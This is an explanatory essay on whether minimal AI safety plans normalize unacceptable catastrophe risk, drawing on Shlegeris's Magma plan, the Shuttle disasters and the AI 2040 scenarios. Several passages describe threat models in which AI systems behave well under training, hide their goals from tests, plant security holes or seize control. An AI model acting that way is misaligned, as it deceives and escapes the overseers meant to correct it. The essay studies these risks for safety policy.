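# Objections that minimal AI safety plans normalize unacceptable catastrophe risk

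## What minimal safety plans are and why halt advocates object to them

A minimal AI safety plan is a list of precautions for a company that is about to build very capable AI, has little time to prepare, and cannot expect any government to slow it or its rivals down. The researchers who write such plans think a company may soon be in that position. Several of them put the chance that AI systems would seize control of the world at ten percent or far higher, even if the company took every precaution on the list. Other researchers and campaigners want governments to stop the development of the most powerful AI altogether, and they think publishing such plans is a mistake or worse.

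### Takeover, superintelligence and racing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Many AI companies openly say they want to build something like this.

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. Engineers build these systems by running an automatic training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than by writing its behavior line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will pursue in circumstances unlike its training. Scher and colleagues argue that a capable enough system whose goals left out human survival might kill people on purpose, for instance to stop them from building a competing AI, or as a side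 effect of whatever else it was doing. A system is misaligned if it has goals its makers did not intend, and alignment is the work of preventing this.

Catastrophe risk is the probability that humans go extinct or permanently lose control. Some published figures measure something slightly different. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has given a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could also cover a terrible war. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, on the assumption that AI already outperformed humans at every task. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk of AI takeover, or of the risk that would remain if a developer followed a particular plan.

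Companies or countries race when they build more capable AI quickly because they fear that rivals will do so first. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, has indicated that he joined in because he believed the race would happen without him anyway. Each racer might prefer that everyone slow down, but see nothing to gain from slowing down alone. Racing also leaves less time for safety work, and that time may be short anyway, because once AI systems can do AI research themselves, the step from human-level to far superhuman systems might take months or a few years. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view, since whoever builds superintelligence first gains nothing if they cannot control it.

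### Planning for a developer that will not wait

In early 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organization Apollo Research imagined a company asking him for a safety plan in *What's the short timeline plan*. The company believes it will build human-level AI by 2027 and will carry out whatever plan he gives it, as long as the plan delays it by no more than three months. Hobbhahn wanted to have a good answer ready, so he assumed for the sake of the exercise that nobody is willing to stop racing. *Planning for extreme AI risks* (2025) has a similar setup, in which an imaginary company called Magma is a few months from the frontier and expects AI to take over AI research within three years.

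These assumptions about politics are deliberately pessimistic. The reasoning is that a plan that works without help will still be useful if help arrives, whereas a plan that depends on a treaty is useless to a company if there is no treaty. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, states the same preference more generally in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023), a survey of possible measures. He favors measures that help a little if they succeed a little, and that help even when people badly neglect the other measures.

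Minimal safety plans are fairly similar. The developer monitors what its AI systems do and, where possible, how they reason. It limits what they can access, on the assumption that some of them may be working against it. It tests them for dangerous abilities and signs of deception, and guards them against theft. It then uses the first systems of roughly human ability for safety research, in the hope that they will make their more powerful successors trustworthy. Anthropic has published an approach for short timelines in which the company goes back and tries again whenever it sees serious warning signs. Its researchers say they are not certain that this process would end with a safe system.

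Minimal safety plans ask for little compared with more demanding ones. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks plans by the political and institutional will behind them. In Plan D, near the bottom, a small team inside the company gets limited computing power for reducing risk. In Plan E, the lowest, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The estimated chance of AI takeover rises from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E.

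A minimal plan leaves out politics. A reader of Hobbhahn's post pointed out at the time that if Hobbhahn assumes governments will not act, the plan excludes all the work that might get them to act. The reader thought the assumption was reasonable and did not mean this as a criticism, but the omission is close to halt advocates' central objection.

### What a halt is and who wants one

A halt is an enforced international stop to the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is the fullest account of the idea. It is a research agenda from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. The team describes a global moratorium that would last until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. It wants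 governments to build the necessary monitoring and legal machinery, which it calls an "off switch", in advance. People who doubt that a halt is needed today could still support building the switch in case one is needed later.

The same agenda describes four broad scenarios for the future. In the "light touch" scenario, which is the one minimal plans assume, private companies compete and governments mostly stand aside. The MIRI team calls this scenario "extremely unsafe" and considers the risk unacceptable in every scenario except the halt.

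The demand has spread well beyond MIRI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organization, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely, and strong public support. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to the Cognitive Revolution's podcast debate about it, *Superintelligence*. Tens of thousands of people signed. The institute's president, Max Tegmark (2025), wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that he had offered it to the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies and that none of them signed. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI reports in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) that 112 lawmakers support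 its campaign on superintelligence and extinction risk. That campaign asks for binding regulation, so lawmakers who support it do not necessarily support a halt.

In this dispute, a halt advocate believes both that a halt is the right response and that continuing under present conditions is unacceptable. Many people believe only the first. Tegmark divided the field into those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who do not want to race, and one commenter replied that he fitted neither description. He thought that people should try for global coordination while also investing in safety for "more rushed worlds", and that a relatively responsible developer should not stop on its own. Most defenders of minimal plans hold views close to his.

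### Less bad, or acceptable?

Suppose a company will go ahead with an AI project no matter who objects. To use invented numbers, the chance of an AI takeover is 40 percent if the company takes no special care and 20 percent if it follows a certain plan. Two claims about the plan are then easy to confuse. The comparative claim is that following the plan is less dangerous than what would otherwise happen, which is obviously true in this example. The absolute claim is that the remaining risk is low enough to be acceptable. The comparative claim doesn't establish this, and a 20 percent chance of losing the world is too high by any ordinary standard.

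People who propose safety plans usually claim only that their plans are better than the alternatives. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. That is far more than a minimal plan asks for, yet the scenario's subtitle is "The least bad plan we currently know of". Hobbhahn offered his suggestions as the least a developer should do, and wrote that he did not think they were "anywhere near sufficient". Karnofsky believes humanity has a real chance of avoiding AI takeover even if safety efforts stop growing, but he adds that such a chance "is obviously not good enough".

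The trouble starts when people repeat the plan without the caveat. A legislator who hears only that serious researchers have a plan may reasonably conclude that the problem is being handled. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two early and blunt advocates of stopping, say they ran into roughly this problem. In their 2023 post *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*, they describe being told repeatedly that most of the safety community disagrees with them and that there is an acceptable way to continue.

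People also make the opposite mistake, inferring that a plan makes things worse because the 20 percent risk it produces is intolerable. Halt advocates compare risks when they defend their own proposal. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up real benefits and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they recommend it because they consider racing more dangerous. They also say that a five-year pause might reduce risk substantially and still not be enough, which separates the question of whether a plan reduces risk from whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

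Both sides compare options, but much of their disagreement is about which options to include. A minimal plan looks terrible next to a halt, if a halt is really available, but it looks good if the only alternative is the same company taking no precautions. Which comparison is right depends on politics, which the people arguing can change, so halt advocates object to treating the absence of a halt as a fixed fact.

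### The objection in steps

Halt advocates seldom set out their complaint as an argument with premises. Put that way, it runs:

1. If a developer follows the plan, the remaining chance of AI takeover is in the tens of percent.
2. Nobody may impose a risk of that size on other people.
3. Publishing the plan makes it look responsible for a developer to proceed.
4. So publishing the plan does harm.

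Defenders of minimal plans mostly accept the claim about the size of the risk, since the figures are often their own. Some are less sure, such as Karnofsky, who thought it plausible both that aligning roughly human-level AI would be easy and that it would be "fiendishly hard".

They tend to accept the moral principle in the second premise as well, at least for a developer with a free choice. But they deny that it settles the matter when others will go ahead regardless, because a developer that stops may then leave everybody in as much danger as before. Halt advocates partly concede this point. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. But they conclude that everyone must stop together. Every developer in the race can offer the excuse that the others would carry on, so accepting it from one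 means accepting it from all.

Defenders deny the third premise most firmly, and the evidence for it is thin. Leahy and Alfour blame the endorsement of responsible scaling policies, in which a developer publicly commits to add safeguards, or pause, when its models reach stated levels of capability. They say that Amodei used his company's policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. This is two campaigners' testimony about their own experience, and it concerns documents that a company can present as adequate. A plan whose author openly expects a 20 percent chance of takeover is much less convenient to show a regulator. One of their critics also objected that promoting a second-best policy is not dishonest, just as a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because it can pass, provided they don't hide their preference for $20.

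Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who are among the most pessimistic people in the field, disagreed with OpenAI's plan to use AI to help align AI. But they strongly supported OpenAI's decision to disclose the plan, had their colleague Rob Bensinger write up that support, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to disclose theirs. Once a plan is public, outsiders can find its flaws. This example counts against the idea that publishing a plan is harmful in itself. It doesn't quite answer the objection, because a company disclosing its own intentions is in a different position from an independent researcher supplying it with a plan.

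The argument also has a gap, because "does harm" could mean either that publishing has some bad effect or that its bad effects outweigh its good ones. The premises support at most the first claim. To establish the second, a halt advocate would have to show that the extra racing a plan encourages adds more risk than its precautions remove, and both quantities are hard to estimate.

The objection takes several forms. The simplest is that the risk is too high, regardless of how the plan affects anyone who reads it. Another is normalization, in which people change what level of risk they accept without new evidence that it is tolerable. For example, someone who spends years arguing with colleagues who expect near-certain doom may come to see a 20 percent risk as good news. A third is cover, the charge that developers use safety plans and safety researchers as proof that they are being careful.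 *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, makes this charge against alignment research as a whole, saying it helped the three leading companies push ahead "under the banner of safety". The researcher does not claim to know whether the resulting acceleration was bad for the world.

Finally, the complicity objection is that people who help a reckless project share in the wrong. Karnofsky grants that helping an AI company is in a sense "being part of the problem". He replies that most of the people pushing AI forward hardly care about existential risk, so they will not slow down because worried people stay away. He argues that the decision to join should therefore be judged by its effects. He also discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic and owns a significant share in it.

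Defenders of minimal plans mainly reply that developers will probably go ahead whether or not anyone publishes a plan, so a plan that lowers the risk is worth having even if the remaining risk is intolerable. They add that writing a plan does not prevent anyone from campaigning for a halt.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025) agrees with that last point from the pessimists' side. Its author has moved from alignment research to working for an international stop, but still sees no conflict between trying to stop the race and preparing in case nobody can. The author objects that much more money seems to go into preparing for the race than into stopping it, and that many of the people preparing are reluctant to say publicly that stopping would be good.

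## A 2023 alignment plan whose author later called its risk unacceptable

Some of the best evidence that minimal plans can dull a person's sense of danger comes from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization in Berkeley. In early 2023 he gave a conference talk on how he thought developers would, and should, try to align very powerful AI if it arrived soon. In a preface he added when he published the transcript, he regretted how relaxed he had been and wrote that no company should impose on the world the risk that would remain under his plan.

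### The company and its choice

Shlegeris imagined a company called Magma, a name the 2025 plan for extreme risks also uses. Magma is close to building transformative AI, which is powerful enough to change the world drastically once it is used. If Magma holds its AI back, there is a large risk that another developer's AI causes a catastrophe, which Shlegeris called inaction risk. If Magma uses its AI as fully as it can, the AI may seize power, which he called accident risk.

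Magma has reasons other than profit to use the AI. The AI could speed up alignment research, fix the security holes that a hostile AI would exploit, detect dangerous projects elsewhere, or help governments enforce an agreement on AI development. After enough of this work, Magma would have much less to fear from other people's AI. Shlegeris guessed that the critical period would last a year or two, and he saw his job as making that period go well.

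He also assumed that Magma could be a little cautious without immediately losing the race. It could use less capable models or safer but weaker training methods, test more, or choose tasks that humans can supervise easily. But he assumed it could not make everyone else stop, and under that assumption even a quite dangerous plan can be Magma's best option.

### The plan

Developers ordinarily train a model first on a task with easily obtained data, such as predicting text from the internet, and then on the tasks they care about, rewarding answers that look good. Shlegeris saw two ways this could end in AI takeover even if the model scores well. The people judging the answers may be fooled because the model can predict consequences of its actions that they can't. Or the model may behave well throughout training and then act against its developers once it has real power. Holden Karnofsky had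 named this second possibility the King Lear problem, after the king who gives his realm to the daughters who flatter him.

Magma addresses the first problem by having other AI systems help the human judges. It addresses the second by staging situations in which the model seems to have a real chance to seize power and watching what it does. Magma also trains its models to report signs of a takeover in progress, such as security holes that another copy of the model has planted in the company's code. And it keeps AI away from decisions where one bad answer could be disastrous, such as those involving nuclear launch codes.

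A capable enough model could tell fake opportunities from real ones, because it is in principle easier to spot a fake than to construct a convincing one. Shlegeris thought the plan might work in practice anyway. He argued that Magma might be fine even with AI systems that wanted to kill people, as long as they kept failing to do so until the necessary work was done, much as unpopular dictators survive by making coups hard to organize. He told the audience that his overall probability of doom was about 25 percent and fluctuated wildly from day to day. He concluded that the situation was not clearly fine but might be okay.

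### The preface

In the preface, Shlegeris put the chance of AI takeover at "something like 10-20%" if companies follow this kind of plan and deploy transformative AI within ten years. This figure is narrower than the 25 percent in the talk, since it assumes that the companies have taken the precautions. But the audience had already heard a number at least as bad, though not that such a number is terrible.

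In the preface, Shlegeris called it "totally unacceptable" for companies to impose this risk unilaterally, whether one cares mainly about the very long-term future or just applies common sense. The benefits of advanced AI may be enormous, he wrote, but getting them a decade sooner doesn't justify a risk of this size. He wished he had opened the talk by saying that developers in Magma's position should nearly always put a lot of effort into finding an alternative to deployment. He thought following the plan made sense only in exceptionally dire circumstances, which would themselves result from a massive failure of coordination.

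He gave several reasons for having lost sight of this. His own estimate used to be much higher, so 10 to 20 percent felt low. He often argued with people more pessimistic than he was, and got used to showing that a plan was more likely to succeed than they thought. He also saw his job as finding techniques that let developers make the best of whatever situation they were in. He considered it someone else's job to keep the world out of that situation, so he often didn't think about it being unacceptable. Conversations with Ryan Greenblatt and Beth Barnes reminded him. Barnes was developing safety standards for AI companies, and Shlegeris realized that his plan was probably not robust enough to meet the standards she wanted.

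He now found it plausible that people worried about takeover should aim for enough coordination to reduce the overall risk to about 1 percent. One way is to slow down at the end, for instance by automating research over a decade instead of a year. Another is to have much stronger arguments for safety than test results, perhaps from understanding what happens inside a model, or from theoretical reasons to expect that a technique will keep working as models become more powerful. Slowing down in particular requires far more than a single company in a race can do.

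Shlegeris still wanted developers to follow a plan at least as good as his, because he expected that something even riskier would probably happen otherwise. He thought this deserved some effort alongside the search for better plans. He claimed that his plan was less risky than the likely alternative, while denying that its risk was acceptable. Someone who advocates a halt could agree with nearly everything in the preface and still think that promoting the plan does more harm than good.

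### How a bad number comes to feel low

All of Shlegeris's explanation could apply to other people too. His first reason is an example of anchoring, the tendency to judge a number against one already in mind. Suppose a researcher's estimate of the chance of takeover falls from 60 percent to 15 percent (both numbers are invented). The evidence for the drop may be excellent, but it has no bearing on whether a 15 percent chance is tolerable, and 15 percent is still fifteen times the 1 percent target.

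Readers of a published plan could adopt the same anchor. Arguing that a plan is better than the alternative requires comparing its risk with a larger one, and readers may come to treat the larger risk as normal.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has described what looks like the opposite tendency. In *Cutting AI Safety down to size* (2024), she wrote that people who think about AI danger every day become more and more scared, and that she had felt this happen to her. But this could make the anchoring worse, because 15 percent sounds milder in a community as its estimates rise. Elmore's own rule is that a 5 percent chance of extinction or catastrophe is more than enough reason to try to get a pause. One advantage of a fixed threshold like this is that it doesn't shift with the opinions of the people around you.

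The division of labor is harder to object to, since somebody has to work on techniques and it makes sense for other people to work on politics. But it lets everyone treat the acceptability of the risk as someone else's responsibility. A researcher can write the plan because a company might need it, and the company can follow it because a respected researcher wrote it, without anyone having to decide that a 15 percent chance of takeover is worth taking.

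Arguing only about feasibility has a similar effect. If a critic says that a plan will certainly fail, a defender can win the argument by showing that it has an 85 percent chance of success. People can easily forget that the defender has also conceded a 15 percent chance of existential catastrophe. Halt advocates are partly responsible for this when they attack plans mainly by predicting that they will fail.

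Whether this amounts to normalization depends on how strictly one defines the word. Shlegeris's attention had lapsed, but he had not adopted a laxer standard and defended it. As soon as colleagues pressed him, he applied the ordinary standard, and his plan failed it. An audience listening to a relaxed speaker can't easily tell a lapse of attention from a laxer standard, but the lapse is easier to correct, and in his case a few conversations were enough.

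### The Space Shuttle comparison

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on NASA is the best-known account of experts growing used to danger. She coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how people gradually redefine a departure from the expected as normal. Her original case was the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which killed all seven people aboard.

Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas from escaping between the segments of the Shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had not expected the gas to erode the seals. When it did, engineers analyzed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which covers the loss of a second Shuttle, that first decision was the turning point. After that, engineers took further erosion as a sign that the joint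 was behaving as predicted, and each safe return made slightly worse damage look acceptable. The board found the same pattern in NASA's handling of the foam that broke off the fuel tank and led to the loss of Columbia. Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so the board's agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the official report had made the managers look amoral and calculating, but that in the archives she found an agency consistently following its own decision procedures. Part of her explanation is what she calls structural secrecy in *System Effects*. Senior reviewers depended on the project groups for their information, so they mostly passed along the groups' conclusion that it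 was safe to fly. This resembles the division of labor in Shlegeris's account and requires no bad faith.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reports estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew that range from roughly 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. Engineers also disagreed with each other about the chance of main engine failure. Those at NASA's Marshall center estimated 1 in 300, and those at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000.

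Feynman suggested that managers either exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability to keep government funding or sincerely believed their figure, in which case they had hardly been talking to their own engineers. He also described how NASA had loosened its rules. For example, the aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, while NASA ended up counting only a blade that had broken completely.

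Even the engineers were too optimistic about the Shuttle. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used thirty years of flight experience to reconstruct the risk at different dates, and found that it had barely improved over the first 25 flights. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report her estimate of the risk on the first flight as 1 in 12. A collectSPACE news report gives slightly different numbers, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, ending with the Challenger accident. Benjamin and colleagues also say that a detailed analysis just before that accident would have put the risk about five times too low, mainly because it would have missed dangers that only the Challenger and Columbia accidents revealed. One can't simply multiply Shlegeris's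 estimate by five, because it is an overall judgment, not a sum over known ways to fail. But it is a guess about a technology nobody has built yet, and the true figure could be well outside his range.

The comparison with NASA is flawed in an important way, because NASA's managers thought the danger was tiny, whereas Shlegeris said openly that it was large. Feynman compared flying with eroded seals to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that a roulette player knows death may be imminent, which NASA's staff did not. Russian roulette is a much better comparison for Magma, because anyone who had read Shlegeris's preface would know the odds in advance. One bullet in six chambers gives a 17 percent chance of death, which is within Shlegeris's range.

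NASA's confidence also came from 24 flights without a disaster. Nobody has a record of safe handovers to superintelligence, although a developer might be falsely reassured by having released many weaker systems without catastrophe. NASA also had a design specification, which investigators could later use to measure how far its judgment had drifted. Barnes's work on standards gave Shlegeris a similar reference point. The Shuttle history therefore makes it believable that competent, honest people can get used to a danger, but it is little evidence about whether publishing a plan makes other people do so.

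### Whether published plans change what readers accept

Shlegeris's confession shows that the effect can happen to an author, but the normalization objection is mostly about the public, the developers who might use the plan, and the officials who might otherwise restrain them. This part of the objection is plausible but still conjecture, because there appears to be no study of whether reading a safety plan changes how much takeover risk people will accept, and no documented case of a company or an official tolerating more risk because of Shlegeris's talk.

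The closest experiments concern pollution and other familiar business problems. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programs run by companies. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. This is roughly the effect that halt advocates fear.

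A later replication gave the objection much less support. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) found no effect in its full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100, a result that was only marginally significant. The conclusion is about the general public, so it leaves open whether officials are easier to reassure.

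Both studies tested the effect of news that companies were already acting on a problem, so they are more relevant to the voluntary policies that AI companies publish about themselves than to minimal plans.

A candid risk estimate might well alarm people instead. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event where Nate Soares of MIRI argued that superintelligence would threaten human extinction and a moderator raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The share who strongly agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent. Of the 15 who had known only a little about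 the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

This is weak evidence because the audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming premise, some may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted, and the speaker co-wrote the study. He was also making the case for danger, not presenting a plan for living with it. Still, the result gives no sign that plain talk about extinction makes newcomers complacent. The experts may have stayed steady because they had become numb or, just as likely, because they had heard the arguments before.

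Newcomers matter here because they may include most of the people with power over AI. Alfour says that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI. If he is right, most of them have no settled view of the risk that a plan could weaken, and much depends on how they first hear of it. Shlegeris's plan would alarm them if they read it with the preface but reassure them if they read it without.

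This would not be hard to test directly. Researchers could divide legislative staff into four groups. One would read a plan without a risk estimate, the second the same plan with its estimate, and the third the plan with both the estimate and the author's judgment that the risk is unacceptable. The fourth, a control group, would read nothing. Researchers could then ask everyone what level of risk they would tolerate and whether they would support a halt. If support for a halt was lower than in the control group only among those who read the plan without an estimate, authors could avoid most of the harm by doing what Shlegeris did in his preface. If it was lower in all three groups that read a plan, the author of even a candid plan would have to weigh the lost support against the takeover risk the plan removes.

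## The risk estimates attached to the AI 2040 plans

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released on July 9, 2026, recommends one plan and describes four alternatives. Its six authors doubt that governments will follow the recommended plan, and they expect a substantial chance of catastrophe even if governments do. Two of the alternatives are the situations for which people write minimal safety plans, and the authors consider both much more dangerous than the recommended plan.

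### Five plans for an American president

In the scenario, AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 American presidential election, and the winner has to decide how to respond. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, went through the options in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded later that July.

Plan D stands for "default" or "do nothing". American companies race each other and China as fast as they can and hand the work of improving AI to AI systems. Under Plan C, or "burn the lead", the race continues, but whoever is ahead gives up some of its lead to work on safety. It can give up a few months at most before a rival overtakes it. Plan B adds hostile measures to Plan C. The United States gains more time by trying to hold China back, for instance by sabotaging its AI projects. Under Plan S, governments shut everything down. In the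 version the authors sketch, existing AI systems keep running but nobody may build new ones.

Plan A is a slowdown that the United States and China agree on and can each verify. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without this agreement. The two governments stop development for about six months in 2029 while they set up inspections, then let it continue slowly. They stop again in the 2030s, once AI systems match the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment. They allow superintelligence in 2040 only because researchers have solved the relevant problems by then. Otherwise, the governments could have kept waiting.

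Verification is possible because most of the computing power that matters for AI is in data centers too big to hide. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. Companies would have to publish how they train their models. Each country could also destroy the data centers the other had built since the deal, so that if the deal collapsed, neither would restart the race with far more computing power than before.

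Kokotajlo is sympathetic to Plan S and thinks it much more reasonable than Plan C or Plan D. His main worry is that it would not last. A new president could abandon it, leaving the world no better prepared. Alexander points out that New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026 after a suspension over Ukraine. Under Plan A, alignment research continues while the agreement holds, so the agreement needs to survive for only a decade or so. This judgment about politics is tentative, and in an online discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Some halt advocates like Plan A mainly because attempting it might lead to Plan S.

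Plan A is therefore about as far from a minimal plan as a proposal can get short of a halt. It requires two rival governments to cooperate for years and companies to give up their most valuable secrets. Minimal plans are for a company in Plan C, which has a few months to spare, or a safety team in Plan D, which has almost nothing.

Although Ryan Greenblatt co-authored *AI 2040*, these letters don't match the ones in his 2025 ranking, which stood for levels of political and institutional will.

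### The odds of Plan A, and the odds under it

The authors' estimates of the chance that something like Plan A happens range from about 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these were "just our guesses". He thinks a major deal with China and a serious slowdown are both unlikely, and that full publication of AI research is probably even less likely.

In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of the responses, Kokotajlo argues that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. Marius Hobbhahn, who had asked in 2025 what a company should do with only three months to spare, at first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem and was not a fault in the plan. Greenblatt argues that Plan A would still help if governments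 carried out only part of it, or did so badly. If he is right, Plan A has some of the robustness that people usually claim for minimal plans, and the 5 to 20 percent estimate understates its usefulness.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments carried out Plan A. He said that his co-authors' answers vary, and that by their own estimates the plan is "like playing Russian roulette with everyone". He gave the figure in a discussion of concentrated power, so "total catastrophe" may include a permanent human dictatorship as well as AI takeover.

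He thinks the most likely way for Plan A to fail is that regulators approve a dangerous system they believe is safe. This could happen at any time, but he worries most about the first years, when regulators would have little experience. His second worry is that the deal collapses, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI, and both countries go back to racing.

Kokotajlo thinks that under current race conditions, people are more likely than not to lose control of AI. Larsen, a coauthor, described the present course in Axios' *First look* (2026) as a "really scary status quo". Kokotajlo's reasoning is mostly about time. Developers can't rely on tests to catch every serious mistake, because a misaligned system might hide its goals. He expects they would have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different design. The few months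 available in Plan C are probably not enough for this. If only humans did the research, he thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough. His hope for Plan A depends on having a huge workforce of trustworthy AIs doing the research for several years.

On these estimates, Plan A would remove more than two-thirds of the risk from racing, so the case for preferring it to racing is very strong. The case that its remaining risk is acceptable is no stronger than it was for Shlegeris's plan, since 15 percent is in the middle of the 10 to 20 percent range that he called totally unacceptable for companies to impose. Shlegeris was objecting to companies acting unilaterally, and it might matter that governments would be taking this risk openly, under a treaty, though most people in the world would not have voted for either government.

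The group has also run about a hundred exercises in which people role-play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began after the United States and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In roughly two of these, however, governments restricted computing power without finding out what companies were using it for, and little alignment research got done. A new American administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over. In another, the AI systems were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

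Such exercises are good for discovering ways a deal might fail. They can't establish whether the risk is 15 percent or 40 percent, because in many of them the person playing the AI systems decides whether those systems are aligned, which is the main question in estimating takeover risk.

### The roadmap for Plan C

Greenblatt and Larsen also wrote a roadmap for a company in Plan C. They published it as a supplement to *AI 2040* and warned that it was a very rough draft, to be read as internal research notes.

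The risk estimates assume that a responsible company is ahead but that its nearest competitor will overtake it within 1 to 12 months. They also assume that the company's leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of takeover, such as slowing down for several months. However, these leaders lean toward going ahead by default, and they will accept a large chance of takeover to improve their chances of winning.

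Greenblatt and Larsen write that, even so, the most likely outcome of their plan is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI. They don't give a probability, and their wording doesn't necessarily mean it is above 50 percent, since the most likely of several outcomes can have a probability of 40 percent. But it suggests a far higher risk than Kokotajlo's 15 percent for Plan A.

According to the roadmap, the company would have too few resources to achieve a high degree of safety. It would sometimes go ahead despite substantial risk because it believed that waiting for its rivals to act was riskier, and it might never find out how large the risk was. The roadmap briefly discusses whether the company should stop and let its rivals overtake it. It also predicts that real companies will behave much less reasonably than it recommends, so the risk in practice could be higher.

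The two researchers say that the plan will arguably fail, so it is hard to accuse them of making it look safe. The worry about normalization is more plausible for readers who learn about the plan secondhand. Mowshowitz predicted that most people who engage with Plan A will never read it, and he expected them to discuss five points: the world should slow down, this requires a deal with China, someone should monitor computing power, each side should be able to destroy the other's computing power, and change would still be very fast. The risk of catastrophe was not on his list. If he is right, publishing risk estimates doesn't ensure that people who discuss the plan will know about them.

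### Why the numbers don't line up

Some other writers on realistic responses to AI risk have published estimates too. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a report on whether AI systems that seek power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the question into six steps, estimated the probability of each given the previous ones, and multiplied them to get about 5 percent. By 2022 he had raised this to more than 10 percent. Holden Karnofsky gave no percentage in his 2023 playbook.

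| Who and when | Estimate | Of what | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | About 5%, raised to over 10% in 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | None, so it includes futures in which nobody builds such AI by then |
| Shlegeris, 2023 | 10–20% | AI takeover | Companies follow a plan like his and deploy transformative AI within ten years |
| Karnofsky, 2023 | A "nontrivial chance" of success | Avoiding AI takeover | Safety efforts hardly grow |
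| Greenblatt, 2025 | 7% to 75% | AI takeover | From the most political and institutional will (his Plan A) to almost no dedicated effort (his Plan E) |
| Kokotajlo to 80,000 Hours, 2026 | About 15% | Total catastrophe | Governments carry out Plan A |
| Kokotajlo to 80,000 Hours, 2026 | More than 50% | Loss of control | Racing continues as it is now |
| Greenblatt and Larsen, 2026 | "Arguably" the likeliest outcome | AI takeover | A responsible company follows the Plan C roadmap |

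The second column doesn't show that Carlsmith was the least worried, because his original estimate of about 5 percent accounts for the chance that the relevant kind of AI would not be possible and affordable to build by 2070. He gave a 65 percent chance that it would be, and assuming that it is raises his estimate to about 8 percent. Shlegeris assumed from the start that companies deploy transformative AI within a decade, so 8 percent is the fairer figure to compare with his, though the two men were still describing different futures.

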